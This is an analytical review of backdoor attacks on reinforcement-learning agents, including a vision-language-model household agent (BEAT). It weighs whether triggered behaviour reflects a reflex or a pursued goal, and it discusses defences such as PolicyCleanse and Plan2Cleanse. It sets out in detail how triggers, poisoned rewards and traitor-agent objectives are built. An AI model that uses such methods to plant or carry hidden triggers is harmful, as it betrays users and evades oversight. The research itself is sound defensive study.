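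Stepping left in the simulator uses up one step without moving the agent, for a return of $0.9 \times 0.66 = 0.59$. Stepping right starts the random walk, which ends in the lava 73% of the time. An agent whose only goal is to reach the exit should therefore learn to step left. Outside the simulator, that step will take it into the lava.

This expectation is accurate in the simulator, whereas Q-Incept's records are false even about the training episodes. It is also more about avoiding a loss than gaining a reward, since the target action only lets the agent keep control.

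Rathbun and colleagues prove that, as long as random actions are never part of the best policy, an optimal agent always takes the target action in triggered states and still plays the original task optimally. Their experiments come close to this:

- In three simulated robot tasks, Half Cheetah, Hopper and Reacher, PPO agents came within the permitted distance of the target action in 92.4%, 94.1% and 98.5% of triggered states. Adapted versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets managed at most 65.5%. (The trigger was an extra number in the observation, which is presumably easier to learn than a realistic one.)
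- In four Atari games, Daze succeeded in 97.6% to 99.9% of cases with the trigger on 0.3% of steps, and the agents played about as well as clean ones.
- A real robot that normally carries a ball on a plate to a table spun left when it saw a plus-shaped piece of foam, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

The agents also obeyed more often when refusal led to a longer random spell. In Hopper, with the trigger on 1% of steps, raising the setting that scales the spell's length increased the success rate from 40.3% at 1 to 69.9% at 4, 92.4% at 8 and 95.6% at 16. The consequences of refusing evidently drive the training, but this doesn't establish whether the finished network contains any estimate of them.

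### Looking for the expectation

By the grades in the first section, all of this is a fixed response. Moving the obstacles doesn't distinguish a deceived agent from one trained with SleeperNets, because both kinds of training favor the same action in every layout. If two agents take the same action in every triggered state, watching them can't show that only one of them expects a good result.

Their value estimates might. Suppose a car sees the trigger in a state where the target action would really cause a crash, with a next state worth -50. The best ordinary action leads to a next state worth 10 in one case and 2 in another, and the step itself earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a maximum reward of 1, each attack's training implies a different value for the target action:

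| Attack | Value of target action, good prospects | Value of target action, poor prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment of 1 | 1 - 45 = -44 | 1 - 45 = -44 |
| SleeperNets | 1 | 1 |
| Q-Incept | 1 + 9 = 10 | 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 |
| Daze (idealized) | 9 | 1.8 |

A SleeperNets agent should assign the same value to every triggered state. An agent that falsely expects good results from the target action should assign values that rise and fall with its prospects before the trigger appeared, even in states where the target action is about to wreck the car. An experimenter could check this by comparing the agent's value estimates for many scenes with and without the trigger. Neither the Q-Incept paper nor the Daze paper reports this comparison.

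The test is clearest on agents trained with DQN, an algorithm that learns only action values and picks the action with the highest value. Q-Incept reached 92.6% on DQN agents playing Qbert, and Daze reached 96.5%. Any DQN agent that takes the target action must assign it the highest value, whatever the attack, so the test has to rely on the size of the estimate and how it varies, rather than on the ranking alone.

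PPO agents are harder to check. PPO trains a policy, or *actor*, alongside a value network, or *critic*, which rates states rather than individual actions. In most of the tasks, only about half of Q-Incept's triggered steps have a relabeled action, and many of the rest pair a bad action with a low reward. The critic's estimate for a triggered state would therefore mix forged successes with real failures, and might look normal even if the attack worked.

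### The policy may not share the critic's expectation

A deeper problem with inferring a policy's reasons from its critic is that the two may have learned different things. The critic helps train the policy, but the policy can run without it afterward. Langosco and colleagues found such a difference in CoinRun. Their critic gave the highest values to positions just in front of the wall at the end of the level. When they made the wall permeable, an agent that followed its critic would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but their agent went straight through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

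Networks that choose actions also need different information from networks that predict returns. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes an example in which the information needed to predict value perfectly is not enough to choose the best action. Conversely, a backdoored policy might keep only the link from trigger to action and discard everything about the outcome the agent was trained to expect.

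In imitation learning, an agent can link the trigger to the target action without expecting a reward. The attack in *BAFFLE* (2022) plants records in a fixed dataset that combine a trigger, a bad action and a high reward. An algorithm that learns from rewards could come to expect a high reward from the bad action. But the attack also works on behavior cloning, which copies the actions in the data and ignores the rewards. When the trigger stayed on for 20 steps, cloned agents lost 59.9% of their performance on average, and losses across the nine algorithms tested ranged from 44.0% to 65.3%.

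This makes it risky to infer an agent's beliefs from the way someone poisoned it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes trojaned agents as having a "skewed understanding" of the rewards or consequences of particular states. The detector it discusses measures how strongly small changes in normal observations affect an agent's action and value outputs, and a classifier then uses these measurements to separate trojaned agents from clean ones. This helps with detection, but a trained reflex could also cause such differences in sensitivity.

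### Retraining on true consequences

Another way to look for the false information is to correct it by retraining the agent. The retraining has to include the trigger, because otherwise the agent gets no evidence about what happens when it responds to the trigger. *BAFFLE* reports that further training its poisoned agents on clean data changed their average performance under the trigger by between -0.9% and 8.1% across four tasks. *BehaviorGuard* reports that ordinary retraining partly weakens backdoors in single-agent and cooperative tasks but fails in competitive ones.

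Defenders can also search for something that sets off the backdoor and then train the response away, as in *PolicyCleanse* (2022). Success wouldn't show whether the agent acted by reflex or because it expected a good result. A crash lowers the return equally in both cases, so unpoisoned training with the trigger present should eventually remove either kind of response.

The first few updates could differ, though, and the difference should be easiest to see in harmless states. Suppose the target action leads to a next state worth 10, so its true return is 9. A value network trained by SleeperNets predicts 1, so the return is 8 higher than predicted and should briefly strengthen the triggered action. One trained by Q-Incept predicts about 10, so the return is slightly lower than predicted and should weaken the action. This difference would fade as the value estimates adjusted. It would also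 be evidence only about the value network, unless the policy chooses its actions directly from those values.

Planning at deployment can give an agent accurate predictions of its actions' consequences without retraining. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) uses Monte Carlo planning, which simulates possible continuations before acting, to counter a backdoor once the defender has found its trigger. With an accurate simulator, a planner can reject an action that leads to a crash. It would do so even if the action were a reflex, so a successful defense doesn't show that the original policy relied on any expectation about the action's results.

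## Attacks that send the agent to a different destination

An attacker who rewards the agent for reaching a place, rather than for taking a particular action, gives it an incentive to adapt its route. In *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to cross a grid from the bottom edge to the top right corner. If a colored patch appears in its view for a single step, the agent heads for the top left corner instead and keeps heading there after the patch disappears.

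The grid has holes in random places, and the agent fails if it falls into one. It sees only the three-by-three block of cells around it, so it can't plan a route in advance. It also has to remember whether it has seen the trigger. Yang and colleagues therefore used an LSTM, with 64 memory units in one layer and 32 in the next.

### Training two destinations into one network

The agent trained in a normal and a trojaned version of the grid. In the trojaned version, the trigger appears at a random step and changes the correct destination from the top right corner to the top left. The reward depends only on where the agent ends up: 1 for the correct corner, -1 for a hole or the wrong corner, and 0 at every step before the episode ends.

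Yang and colleagues adjusted the mix of the two versions during training. Before each episode, they drew a random number between 0 and 1 and used the trojaned version if the number was above $0.5 + (P_t - P_c)$, where $P_t$ and $P_c$ are the agent's current performance in the trojaned and normal versions. If the agent scores 0.6 with the trigger and 0.9 without it, the threshold is 0.2, so each episode has an 80% chance of using the trojaned version. They also started with small, simple grids and moved on to harder ones.

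A trigger that lasts one step can affect the whole episode because of the way an LSTM stores information. At each step, a memory cell updates its value $c$ by

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is a new value computed from the current observation and the network's previous output. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of the old value to keep and how much of the new one to add. If $f_t$ stays at 0.9 and nothing is added, the cell keeps only 12% of its value after 20 steps. At 0.99 it keeps 82%. Training can push some cells toward the second kind, which then act as a record that the trigger appeared.

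### How often the agent reached the attacker's corner

On the main training grid, which was 17 cells wide and had 30 holes, the backdoored agent and a clean agent with the same network both reached the top right corner in 93% to 95% of untriggered trials. Yang and colleagues then ran 1,000 trials on each of several other grid sizes, with new holes in each trial.

| Grid width | Holes | Trigger shown: backdoored agent reaches top left | No trigger: backdoored agent reaches top right | No trigger: clean agent reaches top right |
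|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 54.9% | 94.6% | 92.8% |
| 11 | 11 | 90.6% | 95.4% | 98.1% |
| 11 | 22 | 70.1% | 93.9% | 85.6% |
| 15 | 15 | 97.6% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| 19 | 38 | 92.3% | 93.7% | 95.2% |
| 23 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 23 | 46 | 96.5% | 91.4% | 96.4% |
| 27 | 27 | 99.6% | 79.5% | 99.8% |

The last row is good evidence against a fixed response. Getting from the bottom of that grid to the top takes at least 26 moves, and about 4% of the cells are holes. An agent that always followed the same route would miss all the holes in only about 37% of trials, even by the shortest route. The triggered agent reached the corner in 99.6% of trials, so it must have been changing its moves to avoid the holes. It also can't have learned to take a set number of steps to the left, because the grid was much wider than the one it mainly trained on.

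The trigger worked worst in small, crowded grids. Without the trigger, the agent got through the same kind of grid about 94% of the time, so its ability to avoid holes doesn't seem to be the problem. Yang and colleagues suggest that in a small grid the memory cells may not have time to settle after the trigger. Another possibility is that the trigger sometimes appeared when the agent was already near the top right corner. The success rates don't separate trials that ended in a hole from trials that ended in the wrong corner, and that breakdown would help to decide between these explanations.

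In large grids the problem is the reverse. The backdoored agent's untriggered success falls to 79.5% at a width of 27, while the clean agent's stays near 100%. In the empty grid of width 23, the backdoored agent went to the attacker's corner without any trigger. That grid has no holes to vary, so all 1,000 trials were identical, and the 0% untriggered success in the table represents a single failure. We can't learn anything about the trigger from the 100% triggered score in that grid, because the agent would have gone to that corner anyway.

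On the other large grids, too, some of the triggered successes might have happened without the trigger. At a width of 27, though, at most 20.5% of untriggered trials can have ended at the top left, so the trigger accounts for at least 79 percentage points of the 99.6%.

### Changing the destination by editing memory

To find out how the trigger works, Yang and colleagues recorded the memory of a clean agent and a backdoored agent over 350 trials in each version of a crowded grid, with the trigger always appearing at step 12. Some memory units didn't react to the trigger, and others reacted briefly, then returned to normal. A third group, found only in the backdoored agent, moved out of their normal range and stayed there for a long time.

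They then changed the values of some of these long-lasting units by hand while the agent crossed the grid. The agent still avoided holes, but its destination switched from the user's corner to the attacker's, or vice versa. They describe a similar effect in other backdoored agents but give no success rates for the edits, so we don't know how reliable the switch was.

The accidental switches fit the same account. In the empty grid, the long-lasting units left their normal range between steps 23 and 30 and the agent went to the top left, although it had seen no trigger. In another trial, the agent had seen the trigger, but one of these units dropped suddenly at step 20 and the agent failed to reach the attacker's corner. Yang and colleagues think the gates malfunction in surroundings very different from the training grids.

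The edits changed the units directly, so they are stronger evidence than a correlation between memory and behavior. They suggest that the network uses the same skills to get past holes on the way to either corner, and that a separate record determines which corner it heads for. A policy that had learned one long sequence of moves for each corner would be unlikely to work like this.

But the record doesn't necessarily represent a destination. During training, the network only needed to store whether the trigger had appeared. An edited unit might signal to the rest of the network that the trigger has appeared, that the agent should go to that square, or just that it should lean left, and all three would leave hole avoidance intact.

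### A corner or a direction

The attacker's destination was in the top left corner in every episode. An agent could therefore succeed by heading up and left, going around any holes, and following the edges of the grid until it reached the corner. This rule is consistent with the success rates at every grid size and with the memory edits. The same ambiguity arose in CoinRun, where agents that seemed to be seeking the coin were going to the right-hand end of the level.

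The small field of view makes the simpler rule more plausible. The agent can't see its destination until the two are adjacent, so it must steer by something else for nearly the whole journey. If the attacker's square were moved, the agent's observations would not change until it got there, so it would not be surprising if the agent failed to find the new square.

Scattered single holes are also fairly easy obstacles, because an agent heading up and left can usually step around them. A long dead end, open only at the bottom right, would be harder, because the agent would have to move away from the corner for many steps. Yang and colleagues mention that a long U-turn might require lasting memory even in a clean agent, but they report no trials designed to require such a turn.

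By the grades in the first section, this agent is target-seeking, because it reaches the same place by different moves when the holes change. It is unclear whether its target is a particular square or the far end of the grid in a particular direction. Its behavior isn't evidence of outcome sensitivity either way, because reaching the top left after the trigger earned the same reward throughout training.

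### When the trigger is also the target

In Ashcraft and Karra's lava grid, a cross or T of lava squares makes the agent head for that shape instead of the exit. A line of lava with one gap crosses the grid, and three extra lava squares join it to form the shape. The positions of the line, the gap and the extra squares can all vary, so the agent can't rely on one fixed sequence of moves to reach the shape.

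The agent may be following a rule as simple as "turn until the shape is in front, then go forward". The shape is both trigger and destination, so an agent that can see the trigger can also see which way to go, and rearranging the grid can't separate the two. An agent with a lasting goal would keep heading for the shape after losing sight of it. This agent has no memory, so it would presumably go back to looking for the exit.

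In the game Pursuit, several pursuers have to surround an evader that moves at random. Ashcraft and Karra, who also trained a Boxing agent to lose, used this game to try to teach an agent a goal that is less like a destination. They trained four pursuers normally, then retrained one with a different reward. It earned the usual capture reward when it saw that it was one step away from completing the surround, lost reward for completing it, and got nothing otherwise. After about 1.2 million frames, its average reward had settled at around 250, so it often got within a step of a capture without making it.

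Because the evader moves, no fixed action would keep a pursuer in that position. But the agent already knew how to chase an evader before the attack, so it could have kept this skill unchanged and learned one extra response, which is to stop before the last step. A pursuer that did this would look as if it were trying to keep the evader almost trapped. The near-capture position also seems to be both the trigger and the target, as in the lava grid. In addition, an average reward doesn't show which moves earned it.

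### Targets that move separately from the trigger

Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) built backdoors in four environments, two of which separate the trigger from the target. The table gives success rates for the models they chose for detailed study, then the share of all backdoored models, including some with other triggers and settings, that learned the triggered task to a 95% standard.

| Environment | What counts as success with the trigger | Backdoored agents | Clean agents shown the trigger | Backdoored models reaching 95% on the triggered task |
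|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | Entering any lava | 98% | – | 242 of 450 |
| Randomized LavaWorld | Entering the lava pattern that serves as the trigger | 93% | 23% to 25% | 99 of 741 |
| Colorful Memory | Choosing the wrong one of two objects | 100% | 2% to 5% | 242 of 360 |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | Driving to the red circle | 98% | 3% to 4% | 239 of 240 |

The triggered agents in LavaWorld may well have been steering toward the lava, but the success rate can't show it, because an agent could reach lava without using any information about where it was. The trigger adds to or multiplies every number in the agent's observation, and any lava square then counts as a success. The agent starts in a corner, and a line of lava with a single gap crosses the whole grid. An agent that walked all the way round the edge would have to cross that line twice, and the gap can only be at one of the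 crossings, so the agent would always end up in lava.

Such a simple rule would not work in Randomized LavaWorld, where ten single lava squares lie scattered around the grid and the trigger is a plus sign of five more. The trigger is still the target, as in the earlier lava grid, but the agent has to enter one of those five squares and so must distinguish the plus sign from other lava. Ashcraft and colleagues also count an episode as correct if the agent reaches the exit without ever seeing the trigger, which presumably explains why clean agents score as high as 25%.

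This behavior was also hard to train. Only 13% of the backdoored models reached the 95% standard on the triggered task, compared with 84% on the normal one. The 93% success rate comes from models selected for scoring at least 90% on both tasks, so it reflects what an attacker can get by training many agents and keeping the best.

#### Choosing the object that doesn't match

In Colorful Memory, the agent starts in a room with either a green ball or a green key. It walks down a corridor, finds a ball and a key at the far end, and has to choose the one that matches. The walls have random colors, and a particular pattern of colors is the trigger, which should make the agent choose the object that doesn't match.

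Which object was in the room and which side each object is on vary from episode to episode. An agent that always turned left after the trigger, or always chose the ball, would be right only about half the time. The backdoored agents chose the wrong object in 100% of triggered episodes, so their choice depended on what they remembered as well as what they saw. (Ashcraft and colleagues selected them for perfect scores.)

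This could mean that the trigger gives the agent a new target, "the object that doesn't match", or that the agent works out the correct turn as usual and then makes the opposite one. With only two objects, these rules always produce the same choice. Adding a third object would distinguish them, although the agent might not respond sensibly to an object that wasn't in its training.

At first, agents also often chose the wrong object when the wall colors merely resembled the trigger. Ashcraft and colleagues reduced these errors by giving half of the clean training environments wall patterns that nearly matched the trigger. The problem was similar to the accidental switching of the LSTM memory in Yang and colleagues' empty grid.

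#### Driving to the red circle

Modified Safety Gymnasium has the clearest case in this group of an agent seeking a target that moves independently of the trigger. The agent drives the two front wheels of a simulated three-wheeled car. Normally it should reach a green circle and avoid a red one, both placed at random. Several cubes wander around the area. When two of them stay at particular angles on either side of the car, the agent should go to the red circle instead.

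The two cubes move with the car, so their position gives no clue to where the red circle is. The same trigger must lead to a left turn in one episode and a right turn in another. Backdoored agents reached the red circle in 98% of triggered episodes and the green one in 98% of untriggered ones, while clean agents shown the trigger reached red in only 3% to 4%. A constant turn or a habit of driving straight ahead couldn't produce this result. Ashcraft and colleagues didn't select these 80 models for their success rates, so the result is less biased in the attack's favor than the other three.

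The car has a sensor that gives the distance and direction of each circle. An agent could therefore reach red by turning toward it at every moment, without any memory or planning, and the reward encourages this. With the trigger present, the agent receives at each step

$$\bar R(s) = (d_{\text{red}} - d'_{\text{red}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bar\alpha\,(d_{\text{green}} - d'_{\text{green}}),$$

where $d$ is the car's current distance from a circle and $d'$ is the distance it will have one step later at its current velocity. The weight $\bar\alpha$ is 0 when the green circle is at least one unit away and rises to 1 as the car gets close to it. The agent also gets a bonus for reaching red.

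When both circles are more than a unit away, the agent gets a reward of 0.1 for driving 0.1 units closer to red, whatever happens later. It is therefore rewarded for approaching as well as for arriving, and we can't tell from training alone which of these its behavior depends on.

Steering toward red is enough to produce target-seeking behavior, at least in this simple setting. The policy may be using its normal skill at reaching green circles, with the readings for the two colors swapped. But the car never has to drive away from the circle to reach it in this test. The cubes can slow the car, but it can push them aside, so driving straight at the target will usually work. A car that can only steer toward the red circle should therefore score about the same as one that would find a way around a wall.

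### Steering a team toward a chosen state

A destination can also be a state of the whole environment, such as a particular arrangement of units in a game. The SleeperNets paper, by Rathbun and colleagues, describes *One4All* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) as an attack on cooperating agents that makes an agent "move towards a particular state in the state space". By that description, *One4All* would count as an attack on the agent's destination.

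But *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes *One4All* differently. In its account, the trigger is the distance between agents, and one agent then performs a specified action that makes the team fail. Its comparison of attacks lists the method as rewarding a target action, with an immediate effect, so on this account *One4All* trains a reflex.

Both descriptions could be partly right if the attackers rewarded an action because it moved the agent toward a state they had chosen. The entry in the comparison shouldn't settle the question, because the comparison uses rough categories. For example, it puts Yang and colleagues under "reverse reward", although their agent earned a reward for reaching a different corner and still lost reward for falling into a hole. The attack by Zheng and colleagues is weak evidence for either side until it is clear what reward they used.

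BLAST itself uses a chosen state more explicitly. Fang and colleagues trained teams to play battles in the strategy game StarCraft, then retrained one agent as a traitor and left its teammates unchanged. An enemy unit sets off the backdoor by making a particular series of moves near the traitor over four or five steps. For the next 20 or 40 steps, depending on the battle, the traitor's reward is

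$$r = (1-\lambda)\,r^{FS} + \lambda\,r^{AD}.$$

The first term, $r^{FS}$, rewards the traitor for bringing its teammates closer to failure. To choose a target, Fang and colleagues record the team in play, find the step with the lowest team reward, and save what each agent observes immediately afterwards. The traitor then loses reward in proportion to how far its teammates' next observations are from those saved ones:

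$$r^{FS} = -\sum_i d(\hat{o}_i, o_i^{\text{fail}}),$$

where $\hat{o}_i$ is what teammate $i$ observes next, $o_i^{\text{fail}}$ is the saved observation, and $d$ is the distance between them.

The second term, $r^{AD}$, rewards the traitor for changing what its teammates do. The researchers run the simulator forward one step with the action a loyal agent would have taken, rewind it, and run it again with the traitor's action. The traitor earns a point for every teammate whose next action differs between the two runs.

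The attack reduced the team's winning rate by 84.4% with the failure-state term alone, by 16.4% with the second term alone, and by 96.7% with equal weights. These are relative reductions, so a fall from 95.6% to 3.1% counts as 96.7%. They differ from the attack success rates used so far.

The reward is for a result, since the traitor's actions earn nothing unless they affect its teammates. Lost games don't show that the traitor learned to steer them toward the saved state, though the reward makes this plausible. To check, we would need to know how close the teammates came to the saved observations, and whether a different saved state would have led the traitor to move them elsewhere.

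In StarCraft, the target state saved as a "failure" might also be an ordinary moment in which nobody hit anything. The team earns rewards for damaging and killing enemies and apparently never gets less than zero, so many steps could tie for the lowest reward, including ones before any fighting starts.

Fang and colleagues examined some recorded battles. After the trigger, the traitor left the main fight but stayed where its teammates could see it. Some of them followed it into bad positions, the team stopped concentrating its fire on one enemy at a time, and eventually every unit died. The traitor may have been luring its teammates away, or it may have been following a much simpler rule, "walk away from the fight", because the teammates' normal training might have led them to follow. Comparing the traitor's path when its teammates stood in different places would help distinguish the two,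 since an agent that was luring its teammates would have to adjust its path to where they were.

The attack also worked in Pursuit, with eight pursuers and ten evaders. The loyal pursuers' rewards fell during the attack and mostly stayed low for a while afterwards, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the traitor having drawn them into bad positions. The traitor's absence alone would also slow the captures, although it is less clear why that effect would last after the attack.

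### Learning an errand from demonstrations

An agent can also learn a multi-step triggered task by copying demonstrations, without any reward for the result. In *BEAT*, Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in household agents that run on vision-language models. In one simulated home, seeing a knife makes the agent abandon its assigned task, pick up the knife and put it on the sofa. In another, seeing a vase makes the agent pick it up and drop it on the floor.

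This is not online reinforcement learning, because the model never acts during training. BEAT has two stages:

1. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce the actions in recorded examples. In the examples of the attack, an ordinary agent works on its task until the trigger comes into view, and then a program with hand-written rules carries out the attacker's errand.
2. In *contrastive trigger learning*, the model sees pairs of images with the same history, one with the trigger object and one without. Training makes it prefer the attacker's action for the first image and the ordinary action for the second.

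The attack counts as successful only if the home ends up in the state the attacker wanted, which is a stricter test than checking for a single action. With both stages, the knife errand succeeded in 77.9% of cases for the model Qwen2-VL-7B and 74.1% for InternVL3-8B, and the vase errand succeeded in 59.2% and 80.8%, respectively. Successful attacks took nine steps on average.

The test cases used combinations of room, task and trigger position that were absent from training, so the agents weren't just replaying recorded sequences. Zhan and colleagues also tested knives in unlikely places, such as bathrooms, gardens and supermarkets. The agent switched to the attacker's goal 92.3% of the time, though this figure doesn't show how often it then managed to put the knife on a sofa.

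Starting the errand and finishing it seem to depend on different parts of the training. When Zhan and colleagues left out the first stage of training, Qwen2-VL scored up to 0.993 for switching at the right moment, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed triggers and false alarms, but it finished the errand in only 58.1% of cases. In Yang and colleagues' grid agent, the switch was also separate from the skill of getting past obstacles.

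It is harder to tell how much of the flexibility comes from the model. In the home with the knife, the agent doesn't control its legs and arms directly, but issues commands such as "move to this object", "grasp" and "put on top", which the simulator carries out. A nearly fixed list of commands (go to the knife, grasp it, go to the sofa, put it down) can work in many rooms because the simulator supplies much of the variation in movement. The agent still has to find a sofa that it can't see yet, so some of the adaptation probably comes from the model.

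The agent sometimes failed the knife errand after starting it, particularly when a movement went wrong and it had to recover. Zhan and colleagues suggest adding demonstrations of such failures, because the existing demonstrations mostly show the best sequence of actions. The vase errand was harder when the agent was already holding something, since it had to put that object down first.

We would expect this from an agent that learned to copy the demonstrator's actions but not to keep trying until the knife is on the sofa. We would also expect it from a clumsy agent that was trying to put the knife there. Qwen2-VL finished only 18% of its ordinary tasks in the same home, so it often failed even when its instructions told it what result to achieve. A fairer comparison would measure how often the agent recovers from the same failed movement during an ordinary task and during the attacker's task.

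## Attacks that train the agent to lose

Instead of choosing a destination, an attacker can reverse the sign of the task's own reward, so that the agent gets more reward for scoring lower. Such an agent seems to have the clear aim of losing, which can take skill. In a race, for example, a runner who wants a rival to win has to keep out of the rival's way. But agents can also lose by falling over, freezing or flailing, which may produce the same final score.

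Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, planted a losing policy in simulated robots that compete in pairs. Some are humanoids with 17 joints and others are four-legged "ants" with eight. They play three games:

- In Run to Goal, two agents start face to face and each tries to reach its finish line first.
- In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker. There are no ties.
- In Sumo, an agent wins if it has touched its opponent and is still standing when the opponent falls. If the opponent falls before any contact, the game is a tie.

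The trigger is the opponent standing still for a short time, so the attacker only needs to play against the victim, not alter its observations. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) describes BackdooRL as the only existing attack designed for two-player competitive games. The evidence on triggered losing in such games therefore comes from very few experiments.

### Training a loser and copying it

In the first stage, Wang and colleagues fix the opponent's policy and train an agent to maximize

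$$\sum_t \gamma^t (c - R_t),$$

where $R_t$ is the game's normal reward and $c$ is a negative constant. The minus sign in front of $R_t$ makes low scores attractive, and $c$ penalizes every extra step. The attackers want a quick failure because the final agent has to remember the trigger, and an LSTM's memory fades.

The per-step penalty $c$ can change what the agent learns to do. Suppose the agent can fall over now and tie, or wait $n$ steps and lose. Ignoring discounting, waiting is better only if the reward for a loss exceeds the reward for a tie by more than $n|c|$. With $c = -1$ and a reward difference of 20, the agent should accept the tie if losing would take more than 20 extra steps.

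In the second stage, the attackers write a program that plays a winning policy until the trigger appears and the losing policy afterwards. They can't give this program to the victim, who would see the switch in the code. Instead, they record its games and train an LSTM to imitate it by minimizing

$$\sum_t \ell(\pi(s_t), a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the recorded action and $\ell$ measures how far the LSTM's action is from it. The recordings leave out the program's own note that the trigger has appeared, so the LSTM has to recognize the trigger from its observations.

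This second formula contains no reward. The first agent earned something for losing, but the copy only learned to match actions.

The copy could still be target-seeking. If the original loser steps left when its opponent approaches on the right, and right when the opponent approaches on the left, the copy can learn both responses. The trigger could also appear at any step in the recorded games, so the copy was trained on losing play from a range of positions.

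The copy had less opportunity to learn how to recover from its own mistakes, because it only saw positions that the original agents reached. An agent that learns from reward gets into awkward positions itself and finds out what works there. As a rough illustration, a copy that makes a serious mistake on 2% of steps has a 34% chance of getting through 54 steps without one, and a 1% chance of getting through 223.

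An experiment in *PolicyCleanse* shows that the copy works much less well when the policy it imitates loses slowly. To evade a detector, the experimenters trained losing policies whose scores fell more gradually, then copied them in the same way. The copies took 14% to 59% longer to fail, and in three of the four games they failed at close to the rate of normal agents. *PolicyCleanse* suggests that the slower losing policies were themselves weaker and that the LSTM couldn't remember the trigger for long enough. If memory was the problem, the agent appeared to aim at losing only while it remembered the trigger.

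### Losing faster than an idle agent

Wang and colleagues compared the original loser, before copying, with an idle agent that takes no action. Both played against a normal opponent.

| Game | Steps to failure, trained loser | Steps to failure, idle agent | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (Ants) | 223.48 | 265.79 | 16% |
| Run to Goal (Humans) | 53.56 | 109.87 | 51% |
| You Shall Not Pass (Humans) | 62.96 | 71.68 | 12% |
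| Sumo (Humans) | 40.23 | 60.87 | 34% |

The loser is faster in every game, so it has learned something more effective than doing nothing. It may have learned something different in each body.

An idle ant blocks its opponent, which then has to spend many steps getting around it. Wang and colleagues point out that an ideal loser would first give way and then stand still. Giving way would be good evidence of target-seeking if the ant moved to different sides for different opponents. The 16% reduction is consistent with that, but also with an ant that always moves left.

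For humanoids, a reflex is a simpler explanation. *PolicyCleanse* treats a fall as the sign that a humanoid's backdoor is active, because a trojaned humanoid has to fall to lose. One that throws itself to the ground will presumably fail sooner than one that goes limp, wherever its opponent is. A reflex could therefore explain even the 51% reduction in Run to Goal.

### Losing or just not winning

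The next table shows how the copied agents did over 1,000 games in each setting. Each cell gives the result with the trigger, then without it, then for normal agents playing each other.

| Game | Games lost | Games tied | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (Ants) | 73.8% / 45.0% / 46.0% | 2.4% / 5.1% / 3.0% | 23.8% / 49.9% / 51.0% |
| Run to Goal (Humans) | 20.8% / 52.2% / 51.2% | 69.3% / 0.7% / 1.4% | 9.9% / 47.1% / 47.4% |
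| You Shall Not Pass (Humans) | 83.0% / 50.1% / 50.5% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 17.0% / 49.9% / 49.5% |
| Sumo (Humans) | 34.4% / 29.7% / 30.1% | 54.7% / 42.2% / 34.4% | 10.9% / 28.1% / 35.5% |

The agents win less often after the trigger in all four games, but only the ants clearly turn to losing. In You Shall Not Pass, an agent that wins less often must lose more often, because the game has no ties.

In Run to Goal (Humans), the trigger cut the agent's losses from 52.2% to 20.8% and raised its ties from 0.7% to 69.3%. The trigger seems to keep the agent from winning rather than make it lose. The 31.4-point fall in losses also conflicts with Wang and colleagues' summary, which gives an increase in failures of 4% to 33%. That range fits the other three games, where losses rose by 4.7 to 32.9 percentage points.

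The row is probably not a misprint, because further tests of the same game gave similar results. With five trigger lengths, the agent tied 84.6% to 95.0% of its games. It tied 80.0% when the opponent shifted to the left instead of standing still, and 74.2% when the opponent bent its left arm.

The agent ties too often to be good at losing, but it may still have learned to lose. If the game's reward is as low for a tie as for a loss, the reversed reward is equally high for both. The trigger may also handicap the opponent, which spends the start of a race standing still and might lose its balance. When the victim falls over, the opponent still has to win alone, and it may fail. Either way, "fall over" describes the behavior at least as well as "make the opponent win".

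Sumo separates falling from losing more clearly, because games without contact end in ties and an agent aiming to lose has to touch its opponent before it falls. Wang and colleagues found that they had to delay the trigger until about 60 steps into the game to allow for this contact. An agent aiming to lose could have walked up to its opponent first, so the need for a delay suggests that this agent tends to fall whether or not there has been contact, although the penalty for extra steps might also have made a quick tie more rewarding than a slow loss. Even with the delay, the win rate dropped by 17.2 percentage points while the loss rate rose by only 4.7, with ties making up the difference.

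The attack failed in the ant version of Sumo, apparently because ants are hard to knock over. *PolicyCleanse* reports dozens of attempts to plant the backdoor there. In these, the trojaned ant mostly stood still and the games ran on to a tie, although an ant with the goal of losing could presumably have walked out of the ring.

The results for ants in Run to Goal are more convincing. When the opponent stood still for 100 steps, the trojaned ant won 5.0% of its games, tied 0.7% and lost about 94%. When the opponent stood still for only five steps, the ant won 40.9%. The longer pause gives the ant a longer head start, which should help a normal agent, so it is hard to attribute these losses to better play by the opponent.

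The losses could still come partly from confusion, because an opponent that stands still is unusual and might upset a clean agent too. Wang and colleagues didn't report how a clean agent responds to the trigger. *PolicyCleanse* offers some evidence against confusion, since it searched for opponent behavior that causes abrupt failures and found none for clean agents. But in Sumo, almost any unusual play could make the trojaned humanoid fail, including an untrained opponent's. The copied policy may have fitted normal opponents so closely that it could not cope with others.

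### What deliberate losing has to beat

An agent that loses on purpose should fail more often than a random agent or an idle one, and it should do so against opponents that play in different ways. The random and idle agents show how much failure comes from not playing properly, and varying the opponents rules out a routine that happens to lose to one of them.

*PolicyCleanse* provides both baselines for BackdooRL. They are trojaned agents trained to respond to the trigger either by acting randomly or by standing still. These agents failed in at most 39.4% of games as ants and at most 75.9% as humanoids.

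The trojaned ants in Wang and colleagues' tests lost 73.8% of games, nearly twice the highest rate for either baseline, though the comparison is approximate because the two papers used different trained agents and triggers. Normal ants lose about 46% of games against each other, so an ant that flails or stands still apparently loses less often than one that is playing to win, presumably because it gets in the way and forces ties. The trojaned ant must be doing something other than giving up, which makes it the best candidate for deliberate losing in these experiments.

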